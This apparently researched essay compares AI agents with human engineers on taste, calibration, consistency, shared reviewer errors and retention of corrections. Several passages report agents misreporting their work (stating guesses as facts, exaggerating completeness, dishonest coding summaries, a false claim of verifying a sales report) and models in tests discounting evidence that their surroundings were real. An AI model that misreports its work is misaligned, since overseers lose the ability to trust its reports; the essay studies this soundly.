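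Anthropic ran an exercise for Mythos 5.2 in which teams had 16 hours to work on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the system card results quoted by Mowshowitz, 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overstating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. The model let people do nearly twice as much work as its predecessor had, but didn't make their plans much more likely to succeed.

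A beginner might make all of these mistakes, and delegators half expect a junior to accept the question as asked. But they don't expect a junior to do three weeks of a specialist's work by the following afternoon, so when an agent does that much work, they may well take it as a sign of experience.

### Code that passes the tests

Tests show whether code works on the cases that someone thought to include, but not whether colleagues will want to keep it. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked project maintainers whether they would merge code that had passed the benchmark's tests.

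SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An automated grader runs tests on the agent's solution to each problem. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 patches written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. It told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

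The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted approval rates still averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

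Only some of these rejections were about taste. The maintainers could give three main reasons for turning down a patch: it didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. The first two are ordinary errors that the tests had missed. Poor quality included verbose code, which is a fair complaint about taste, but also code that didn't follow the project's standards, which may only mean that the agent didn't know them. A new human contributor who made that mistake would hear about it in review and submit another version, but the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR thought better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and didn't claim to have found a limit on what agents can do.

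The 68% acceptance rate is also evidence about taste, because maintainers rejected nearly a third of patches that their own projects had merged. This was partly due to the artificial setup, since reviewers were looking at old problems without their usual automatic checks. But good programmers also disagree about which fixes are elegant and which are clutter, so an agent can't satisfy all of them.

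Code quality improved over the period. The change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly an improvement in quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially lower than that of Anthropic's models. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so a delegator can't use the study to estimate how many patches from a current model a maintainer would reject. The study also offers little evidence about architecture, because the human patches changed about 17 lines on average.

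The benchmark also has faults. In an analysis of coding evaluations, OpenAI pointed out that open-source problem reports and patches often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. A model given only the problem report misses what they agreed, and the tests may require a detail that isn't in the report. OpenAI was concerned that such tests reject good solutions. METR looked for this in a small sample covering 27 problems and found it in one. In that sample, at least, the tests were far more likely to pass something the maintainers didn't want than to reject a good solution.

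Programmers who complain about agents' taste usually say the agents write too much code. In a Hacker News discussion of the METR study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged*, posted by mustaphah (2026), one developer described asking OpenAI's Codex, running GPT 5.4, for a fairly simple tool to find the column names in a database query. The result worked well, but it was about 480 lines long and its structure was hard to follow. The developer suggested simplifications and asked for a new version, which was easier to follow but more than 600 lines long.

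This is one anecdote about a model that newer ones have replaced, but it is a good illustration because the developer had explained what was wrong and how to simplify it. That makes missing context a weaker excuse for the second version. The excuse is strong in other cases, such as Edward Yang's crash reporter, where only someone who knows what the product is for can say whether it is over-engineering.

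### What training rewards

The usual explanation for all this is that reinforcement learning rewards what a machine can score. For code, the simplest reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fail.

Suppose a model can solve a problem with a 40-line fix that passes the tests 90% of the time, or with a 200-line fix that adds checks for unlikely cases and passes 92% of the time. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, and not on how easy the code is to read, it averages 0.90 for the short fix and 0.92 for the long one, so training pushes the model slightly toward the long one.

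One could subtract a small penalty, λ, for each line:

reward = (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of lines)

The compact fix now has the higher average reward whenever λ is more than 0.02/160, or 0.000125. But the training also rewards cramming several steps into one line and leaving out error messages that users need. The maintainers wanted clarity, but the training measures length because it is easy to count. A better measure would be how much trouble the code causes over the next two years, but that is too long to wait during training. People mostly learn which code causes trouble by having to maintain their own.

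METR's findings fit this explanation well. METR described Mythos 5.1 as especially strong where success has a clear, continuous measure and objective feedback is plentiful. A continuous measure helps because the score rises with each small improvement, whereas a pass-or-fail test gives no credit for getting closer. The same contrast appears within biology. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market in their specialty on a task of designing RNA sequences to achieve a high measured score. Yet when biologists asked it for ideas in open-ended work, it rarely offered anything they considered new.

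The habit of extending the user's framing may have a related cause. Models also learn from people's preferences, and Anthropic employs workers to choose between answers. A worker comparing two answers for a few minutes may well prefer the one that does what the question asked to one that says the question is mistaken, especially if checking which was right would take a week. This is a guess, as Anthropic hasn't offered this explanation for its biology results.

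Scoring can't fully explain agents' taste in code. Code quality improved from one Claude model to the next even though the tests in SWE-bench don't measure it. Perhaps Anthropic trained for it directly, or perhaps models that understand code better also write it better. Either way, a weakness in taste at one time isn't good evidence that the weakness is permanent.

### A new construction

The strongest evidence that agents can have taste comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture was that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can reliably distinguish games in which almost all the constraints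 can hold at once from games in which almost none can. The proof implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard.

Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only recombine what they have read. By ordinary standards, a person who found a new construction after experts had failed for two decades would have superb mathematical taste.

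The training explanation predicts success in mathematics because proofs can be checked, and this one has a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. But Lean can't identify on the first day which of ten constructions is worth a month's work, and picking one takes taste. A model may not need to pick well, though, if it can try all ten and use a reliable checker to discard those that fail. The published proof includes only the construction that worked, so it doesn't show how much the model relied on taste and how much on search.

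This might also explain why biologists found so few new ideas in Mythos 5.1, although they were testing a different company's model. An idea for a proof can fail within minutes, with almost nothing wasted. An idea in biology may need months in a laboratory, so the model has to pick good ideas before anyone can test them. Software falls between the two, because an agent can find out in seconds whether its code runs, but nobody will know for a year or two whether a new architecture was a good idea.

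The model also didn't choose the problem. Khot formulated the conjecture, and other researchers spent two decades working out its consequences, so its importance was already known. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The achievement is therefore evidence of the model's taste in methods, but we can infer little from it about the model's taste in problems.

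Most human researchers would fail this test too. Doctoral students often get their problem from a supervisor, and nobody would think a student who proved the Unique Games Conjecture lacked taste. Still, the distinction matters more in software, because deciding which problems to solve is a large part of what separates a senior engineer from a junior one. A company usually has a backlog of vague complaints, some about reports it will switch off in six weeks, rather than a list of its 4,000 most important problems, each stated precisely and with an automatic way to check the answer.

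### Measuring and training research taste

Researchers have begun to test more directly whether models can come up with good ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can match a real discovery. The discovery came from a recent paper that the models had never seen, which introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had to invent a technique that improved performance by as much. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the gain, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

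This result complicates the training explanation, because the agents did badly even though their techniques had a measurable effect on performance. The difference from the speedrun is probably the cost of each attempt. When experiments are expensive, an agent can't try everything and has to guess which idea is worth the money. The cost of getting a score therefore seems to matter, as well as whether there is one.

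The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because Epoch picked a paper that had succeeded, and most research projects don't produce anything as good. To know how the agents compare with an ordinary researcher, Epoch would have to give several researchers the same problem, budget and deadline, and count their failures too. The comparison also covers only one technique, which is a small sample.

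Earlier testing suggests that having ideas and judging them may be separate skills. When METR tried Claude Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning task, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *METR*, an online summary of that work. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement what the model had found. But the model judged the quality of its ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. A delegator who can recognize a good idea would therefore get much more out of such an agent than one who relies on it to pick its best idea.

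Training taste directly is harder than measuring it. A company could collect expert ratings of research plans or arguments, like those in LMCA, and reward a model for agreeing with them. But experts disagree, their time is expensive, and a model might learn to produce what experts like to read. Training on the ratings would also spoil them as a test, the same worry METR had about the speedrun.

Graded examples may help without further training. In Anthropic's RNA task, some runs began with eight scored reports from Mythos Preview's earlier attempts, and Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in these runs. But those runs also had a 24-hour budget for using tools instead of two hours, and twice as much text to work with, so it's unclear how much the examples contributed. The examples also had objective scores, which a team choosing between two architectures doesn't have.

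So far, agents' weakness in judgment and taste hasn't stopped AI from speeding up research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its November assessment of Anthropic, observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. One reason may be that people still supply the taste, and Anthropic's engineers tend to keep the tasks that need it for themselves. But if agents produce twice as many experiments, the same people have twice as many results to judge. They can keep up for a while by judging faster, but eventually either they will approve results they haven't thought about or the agents will have to become better judges.

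## How do an agent's mistakes differ from a person's?

The habits managers develop to cope with a skilled but unreliable senior engineer also help with an AI agent, but less than they would with a person. An agent can seem like such an engineer because it may do brilliant work one day and careless work the next. Most managers have worked with somebody like that. They learn to tell when the engineer is guessing, discount cheerful progress reports, remember which jobs went well, and ask a colleague to check anything important.

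### Confidence as a signal

An engineer who can explain clearly why a database locks up under load usually understands databases, because the explanation is hard to produce otherwise. Someone who doesn't understand tends to go vague or change the subject. A colleague's manner therefore gives most listeners a rough guide to what the colleague knows, though some people bluff well and some excellent engineers explain things badly.

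How much they learn depends on how often the colleague sounds sure when wrong. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a confident answer is right:

odds after = odds before × P(confident | right) / P(confident | wrong)

A language model writes fluently about almost anything, so its fluency is weak evidence that it is right. To take invented numbers, suppose an engineer is right 60% of the time, and sounds confident in 90% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones. When she sounds confident, the chance that she is right rises to 82%. An agent might be right just as often but sound confident in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Its confidence then raises the chance only to 61%.

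Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't help much either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult coding tasks, where a fix changed about four files on average. A second agent running the same model then read each finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. It could look through the code but not run it.

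| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | Working patch rated above a broken one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

The last column shows how often a randomly chosen working patch had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing would give 50%. This figure matters more to a delegator than the overconfidence does. If an agent always overestimated by 40 points, the delegator could subtract 40, but no subtraction helps when good and bad work get nearly the same estimate.

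Kaddour and colleagues found that the reviewing agent was confident in 72% of the broken patches when asked whether the patch was right, but in 45% when told to look for bugs. Looking for bugs roughly doubled the cost of a review, to $0.52. With the GPT model, though, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches alike, so it didn't help to tell them apart.

These models are about a year old, and the tasks were so hard that most attempts failed, which left a lot of room for overconfidence. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including the more recent GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. In recent models, especially Claude models, stated confidence was noticeably closer to the actual success rate. Their ability to tell their own successes from failures improved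 in customer service but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the delegator find the 30% that failed.

An agent's text contains some evidence of trouble, even if a person reading it can't see it. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), a second, lightweight model reads what a coding agent has written and predicts whether the next piece of code will run without an error. Using this model as a gate cut execution errors by 6 to 8 percentage points per call. This is modest progress, because a crash is the easiest kind of mistake to notice. Still, it suggests that agents and people differ here in degree. An agent's confidence is an even poorer signal than a person's, but better tools could narrow the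 gap.

### What agents report about their work

Anthropic collected cases from its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 in which the model fell short of a skilled researcher. The main problems were stating guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerating how complete its work was, leaving important claims unverified, and ignoring key instructions. Anthropic doesn't give a rate for any of these problems, and it picked the cases because something had gone wrong, so a delegator can't use them to work out how many reports to distrust.

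At the ticket company, such a report might say that the agent had verified the nightly sales report from start to finish. The agent did run the tests for two functions and check the settings file, as it reported, but it never ran the sales report, so its conclusion is false.

People bluff about their work too, but mostly about things nobody is likely to check, because getting caught is embarrassing. Mythos 5.1 bluffed about things anyone could have checked in a minute. A manager who is used to people may check the obscure parts of a report closely and trust the parts that are easy to verify, which would let many of this model's mistakes through.

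One advantage of delegating to an agent is that the program running it can save every command and its output, so anyone can look up whether the agent ran a particular sales report. The delegator has no comparable record of a colleague's work.

False reports have also become rarer. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of Anthropic's June system card, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases on one test, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The test presumably used situations likely to prompt misreporting, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary work. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task or to ignore explicit constraints.

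As crude errors disappear, the remaining ones take more knowledge to catch. Mythos 5.1 almost never made up a citation, but it occasionally misstated what a real paper had found. A reader can spot an invented paper with a quick search, but has to know the field or read the paper to spot a misstated finding.

Anthropic reports that testers found the 5.2 models communicate more clearly than earlier versions. That makes a report easier to check, but also more persuasive when it is wrong. In the exercise with bacteriophages and rare earths, Anthropic still judged Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to which technical details mattered, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. What the agent claims to have done still needs checking, even when the writing is clearer.

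Agents and people both exaggerate in their reports, so this is another difference of degree, and newer models have improved quickly. Comparing the agent to an unreliable senior works fairly well here, as long as the manager also checks the easy claims.

### Asking or guessing

A worker who isn't sure what the delegator wants can ask or guess. Suppose an answer takes five minutes of the delegator's time, and a wrong guess means two hours of rework. If p is the chance of guessing right, asking is cheaper when

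(1 − p) × 120 minutes > 5 minutes

which means whenever p is below about 96%. So the worker should guess only when nearly certain. An agent could follow this rule perfectly and still ask far too little, because the rule depends on the agent's own estimate of p. If it thinks it is 97% likely to be right when the true figure is 60%, it will guess every time, and the guesses will cost an average of 48 minutes each.

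Some kinds of scoring also encourage guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than c/(1 + c), so with a one-point penalty the model should be more than 50% sure before it guesses. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 factual questions that it had to answer from memory, and it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 had. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. That change is for the worse wherever a wrong answer does more damage than a missing one.

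An agent may correctly identify a risk and not act on it. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, an agent put the chance of success at 45%, because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. A person with that worry would probably have asked somebody. After the patch was written, the reviewing agent judged that the logic seemed sound and put the chance of success at 82%, but the patch failed.

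When an agent fails to stop and ask, the consequences can be much worse than a lost afternoon. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found that models in misconfigured tests had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Juniors also guess when they should ask, often because they don't want to look stupid. A manager can fix much of that by responding kindly to questions. With an agent, it makes more sense to write down which decisions it must bring back to the delegator, since it can't reliably tell when it should be in doubt. But a longer list means more interruptions, and at some point delegating no longer saves any effort.

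### The same task twice

When an engineer has fixed the billing export once, her manager assumes she could do it again, but an agent that has fixed it once might fail if it started over with the same brief. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and a small difference early on can lead to a different plan. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off where they could, and the results still varied from run to run. They point to causes such as tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are.

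Evaluators therefore use two measures for repeated runs. If an agent has a chance p of success on each run, and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

is the chance that it succeeds at least once in k runs, and

pass^k = p^k

is the chance that it succeeds every time. With p at 90% and eight runs, at least one success is practically certain. The chance of eight successes in a row is only about 43%.

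The first measure is right when something, such as a proof checker in mathematics, can reliably pick out the good result. The second is right when each result goes straight into use. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues for the second wherever agents work without human oversight. If the ticket company's agent handles refunds correctly 90% of the time and nobody checks them, the chance that eight customers in a row all get the right amount is 43%.

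Two agents with the same 90% average success rate can also fail in very different ways. One might have a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Most delegators would much prefer the second, because they can find out which task it fails and stop giving it that one. Rabanser and colleagues score this consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's chance of success on a task, and average the result over all tasks. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores a perfect 1.

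The researchers ran each task five times and found that this score was low for all 15 models, and that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Perhaps larger models can approach a problem in more ways, so their approach varies more between runs. Many models also did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose a lot.

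Newer results are more encouraging. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. The older GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of runs. It passed 44 tasks every time, failed 77 every time, and had mixed results on the other 386, about three quarters of the set. Its estimated chance of passing a task 20 times in a row was 12%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of runs, a fairly modest gain, but its estimated chance of passing 20 times in a row was 47%. If Astra had an independent 58% chance of success on every run of every task, it would pass 20 times in a row only about once in 50,000 tries, so its successes must be concentrated in tasks it can almost always do.

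That makes Astra much more like a person with known strengths. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better, with a 48% chance of passing 20 runs in a row, the highest of any model. Kimi K3 was far less consistent: it passed 94% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its chance of passing all 20 runs was under 18%. Kimi would therefore look like the best of the group in a demonstration, but not over a month of unattended work.

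People vary too. They get tired and have bad weeks, and an engineer given the same problem on two different mornings might choose two different designs. How much a worker varies is a matter of degree, but an agent in a new session can repeat a task from the same starting point, which a person can't do because she remembers the first attempt. This difference in kind makes one good result weaker evidence about the next than it would be with a person. It also lets the delegator run the task five times and compare the results, which no manager could ask of an engineer.

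However, comparing runs reveals only the mistakes that vary between them. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analysis. On the tasks it labels "divert", 11 of 13 agents got no task fully right on all three attempts, and the best did so on about one task in nine. The failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so a delegator who saw three runs agree on such a task might take the agreement as a sign that the result was correct.

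### A second copy as a reviewer

Careful teams have a second engineer check important work. If each of them misses 10% of faults, and they miss different ones at random, only 1% get past both. When their mistakes are correlated, more get through:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the rate at which each reviewer misses faults, and ρ is the correlation between the reviewers' mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors. At that correlation, two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults would together let 3.25% through, about three times as many as two independent reviewers would but about a third of what one reviewer would miss alone.

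Picking the second model from another developer may reduce shared mistakes only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with a method that reads a model's internal state instead of its answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version of the method it rose slightly. A more accurate reviewer would probably help more than one from a different developer. The study used models with downloadable weights and simple claims, so the numbers may differ for a strong model reviewing code.

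In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. They then simulated majority votes among several programs for the same problem. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%.

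Human programmers also share blind spots. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers at two universities separately write the same missile-interception program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from unusually hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which people might also get wrong.

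Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three that voted failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. So teams can benefit a good deal from reviewers whose errors are correlated, as long as they don't rely on a combined error rate calculated by multiplying the individual rates.

Different models' mistakes may be more alike than different people's. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models forecasting 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from earlier research on other questions. The models were also from the GPT-4o generation, but newer models may not be more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models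 were more likely to make the same mistakes, as were models from the same developer.

Agreement between models can even be a sign that they are wrong. Before any work began, Kaddour and colleagues' three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the coding tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When asked to look for bugs in the finished patches, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. That is still poor, but a delegator can at least use the disagreements to decide which patches to check.

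Different models share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson found that people do, and the difference is one of degree. Copies of one model differ from people in kind, because no company can hire the same engineer 50 times. Even two colleagues who went to the same university have worked on different systems and dealt with different failures. Two copies of a model have the same training, and if they read the same instruction file, they differ only in what happens during the run.

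Suppose the ticket company's agent builds its cache of sales totals without accounting for the corrections staff sometimes make after a sale, then writes tests that include no corrected sales. A second copy that reviews the code and tests may well approve both because it is likely to miss the same thing. Someone who handles refunds would probably soon ask about corrections, even without being able to read the code. If no such person is free, the company can run last month's sales, including corrections, through the new program and compare the totals with what it paid the venues.

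## What does feedback teach a person, and what does it teach an agent?

Suppose the ticket company has started building the live web page that will replace its nightly sales report. A worker writes code that draws the page and fetches each venue's sales straight from the database. The reviewer comments, "do not put database calls in this layer".

Programmers often divide a program into layers, such as one that draws pages, one that applies the company's rules and one that accesses the database. If the page code has to get sales figures from the middle layer, every page handles refunds the same way, and the company can change its database without editing every page.

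A junior or an agent would fix this code within minutes. But the delegator also wants the worker not to repeat the mistake on the next page, and that depends on what the worker retains from the correction.

### What a person does with a correction

A junior usually remembers a comment like this, at least by the second time, and applies it to cases the reviewer never mentioned. A month later, when she needs to show whether a card payment went through, she doesn't contact the payment company from the page code, because the same reason applies. She may work out that the rule doesn't matter for a throwaway script. When the next junior makes the mistake, she can leave the comment herself. Some people forget, and some follow a rule for years without knowing why, but the reviewer doesn't have to arrange the learning.

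The best evidence that review comments really teach engineers comes from seating plans. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied engineers at a large American online retailer. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others had members in two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home and the difference disappeared. The researchers could therefore estimate what sitting together had been worth:

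effect of losing proximity = change for one-building teams − change for two-building teams

The subtraction removes any effect the pandemic had equally on both kinds of team. The data covered 1,055 engineers and 174,014 review comments. While the offices were open, engineers on one-building teams received 23.9% more comments on each change they submitted than engineers on multi-building teams. Losing proximity reduced their comments by 18.3%, or about one and a half per change. Only comments from teammates dropped, so it's unlikely that the one-building teams simply had work that needed more discussion.

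Engineers who sat together also asked 48% more follow-up questions, and these exchanges accounted for about half of the effect. At the ticket company, the junior might ask whether the rule also covers the payment service, and learn the reason for the rule from the answer.

To see whether engineers had learned from the extra comments, Emanuel and colleagues also looked at what happened later, when everyone was at home and getting similar amounts of feedback. Engineers who had previously sat with their teams were 2.4 percentage points less likely to add files that someone deleted within six months, and 3.1 points less likely to cause a bug so bad that the team immediately undid the change. These differences are large, since only about 15% of all changes had the first problem and 3.5% the second. The benefit also grew with the number of months an engineer had spent sitting with the team. The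 researchers had no data on code quality from before the closures, so part of the gap may have existed before the feedback. Still, seating often depended on whether there was a free desk nearby, which makes it less likely that the better engineers had all ended up on one kind of team.

This teaching took up senior engineers' time. Those on one-building teams completed 0.76 fewer changes a month than seniors on two-building teams, at a company where a typical engineer made about two a month to the main code. The gap disappeared when the offices closed. One senior engineer, who had felt more productive at home but worried that she was mentoring less, called the findings "a punch in the gut". The company also lost some of the engineers it had trained. During the closures, 1.2% of the engineers from one-building teams left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9% of the others.

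### What the documents leave out

An engineer who asks "why?" often enough learns more than a list of rules. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur called this knowledge a theory and considered it the main product of programming. A programmer who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it handles, why each part of the program is the way it is, and how to add something new. At the ticket company, the theory includes knowing that refunds can arrive weeks after a concert and that venues argue about totals.

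Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written it and another wanted to extend it. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice from the first, but several of its major proposals still ignored features described at length in the documentation and relied instead on patches that would have ruined the design. The first group spotted these problems immediately and suggested simple changes that fitted the existing structure.

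Naur concluded that nobody can recover a program's theory from its documentation alone. An agent has to try at the start of every session, which puts it in the position of the second group. It can read far more than those programmers could and can run the program, so it may recover quite a lot. But code that follows the layer rule doesn't show why anyone wanted the rule. The agent might guess the reason, since many programs have a similar one, but it can't guess that a venue once threatened to sue over a total.

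### Four places to keep the correction

An agent can keep a reviewer's correction in the current session, an instruction file or memory store, a reusable skill, or a later model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Place | How the correction reaches the agent | How long it lasts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current session | It stays in the context window | Until the session ends | A summary leaves it out |
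| Instruction file or memory store | The surrounding program loads it, or a search finds it | Until someone edits or deletes it | The agent reads it and doesn't follow it, or the search misses it |
| Skill | The agent opens it when a task seems to need it | Until someone edits or deletes it | The agent doesn't open it |
| Weights of a later model | Training changes how the model responds | As long as people use that model | The lesson never gets into training, or damages something else |

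A correction within a session can work very well. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described writing an essay with a model one passage at a time. The model's early suggestions were bad, so Patel rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. Its suggestions then became good, but the improvement was lost by the end of the session.

An agent can lose a correction even before a long session ends. When the text no longer fits in the context window, the program running the agent replaces the earlier part with a summary. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code would then often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. At the ticket company, the summary might record that the agent moved a query out of the sales page, but not that the reviewer wanted no queries in any page.

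The usual remedy is to add a line to the instruction file, such as "Page code must not query the database; get sales from the sales service." *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as the agent's long-term memory. A memory store is similar, but the agent often writes the notes itself, and a search retrieves only those that look relevant to the current task, which saves space in the context window. However, a search for notes about refunds may miss one about database calls, and an agent that misunderstood the correction will save its misunderstanding.

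A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with programs the agent can run. The agent normally sees only a short description until it decides to open the rest. The company could write a skill for adding a page, with an example of a correct request to the middle layer and a command that looks for misplaced queries. A skill can hold much more detail than one line in an instruction file, so it suits a correction about a procedure. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) notes in its research review that developers already use skills alongside instruction files, though most of the studies it covers are about the files. The main weakness of a skill is that the agent may not open it when it's needed. For example, an agent asked to fix a typo on the sales page might also tidy up the query there without ever looking at the skill for adding pages.

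Only training changes the model itself. One reviewer's comment rarely becomes part of that training, because the model's developer would have to collect the comment and decide to use it. A comment such as "don't query the database from page code" might also be a bad lesson for other projects, since many small programs sensibly do this. Developers can more easily train away a general fault, such as ignoring a project's existing structure. A company can sometimes train its own version of a model on its code and reviews, but it then has to repeat the training when a rule changes. If the rule were in an instruction file, the company could delete a line instead.

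### Do agents follow written corrections?

Agents often follow the instructions in their configuration files, but much less reliably than the people writing them probably expect. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code to test one very simple rule, that every new or changed function should start with the comment "@tracked". With a 250-line instruction file, the agent added the comment to 68% of functions. Without the file, it added the comment to none of 524 functions, so the file clearly caused the behavior.

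Most of the usual advice about writing these files made no detectable difference. McMillan varied the length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule from the top to the bottom and split the instructions across several files. Even adding a second file that forbade such comments inside functions had no measurable effect. The task mattered much more. The agent followed the rule in 71% of functions when it built a new dashboard, but in 45% when it restructured an existing sidebar. Only one task involved changing existing code, so the lower figure may be specific to the sidebar. If the difference holds more widely, agents will probably follow the layer rule less often in old programs full of examples that break it, which is where the rule matters most.

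The agent also tended to follow the rule less as a session went on. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%:

odds after n more functions = starting odds × 0.944ⁿ

An agent that started at 80% would be down to about 69% ten functions later. The decline was very uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern while analyzing the data and hadn't planned to test for it, so the finding needs to be replicated. Still, it gives delegators a reason to check the end of a long piece of work at least as carefully as the beginning.

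An agent might follow a sensible rule more often than a request for a meaningless comment. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied instructions that developers had written for real projects. They used a model to turn the instructions into small programs that checked the code agents later submitted. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents followed 54% every time, 37% never, and only 8% some of the time.

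A forgetful junior would not produce this split, because they would follow most rules some of the time. Part of the split comes from small samples, since a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant submission, which can only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five, 86% were still at one extreme or the other. A delegator can therefore learn something useful from a handful of tasks. If the agent has ignored an instruction every time so far, repeating it in capital letters will probably not help, and it would be better to rewrite it or enforce it some other way.

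Rules about architecture, like the one about layers, averaged only 38%, but there were just 40 of them, and the difference from other kinds of rule could be chance. The checking programs were also unreliable. The researchers inspected a sample of 94 and found that about three in ten didn't test the instruction properly, often because they treated an example in the text as a requirement. The study also doesn't show what agents would have done without the files, so some of the rules they always followed may describe what they would have done anyway.

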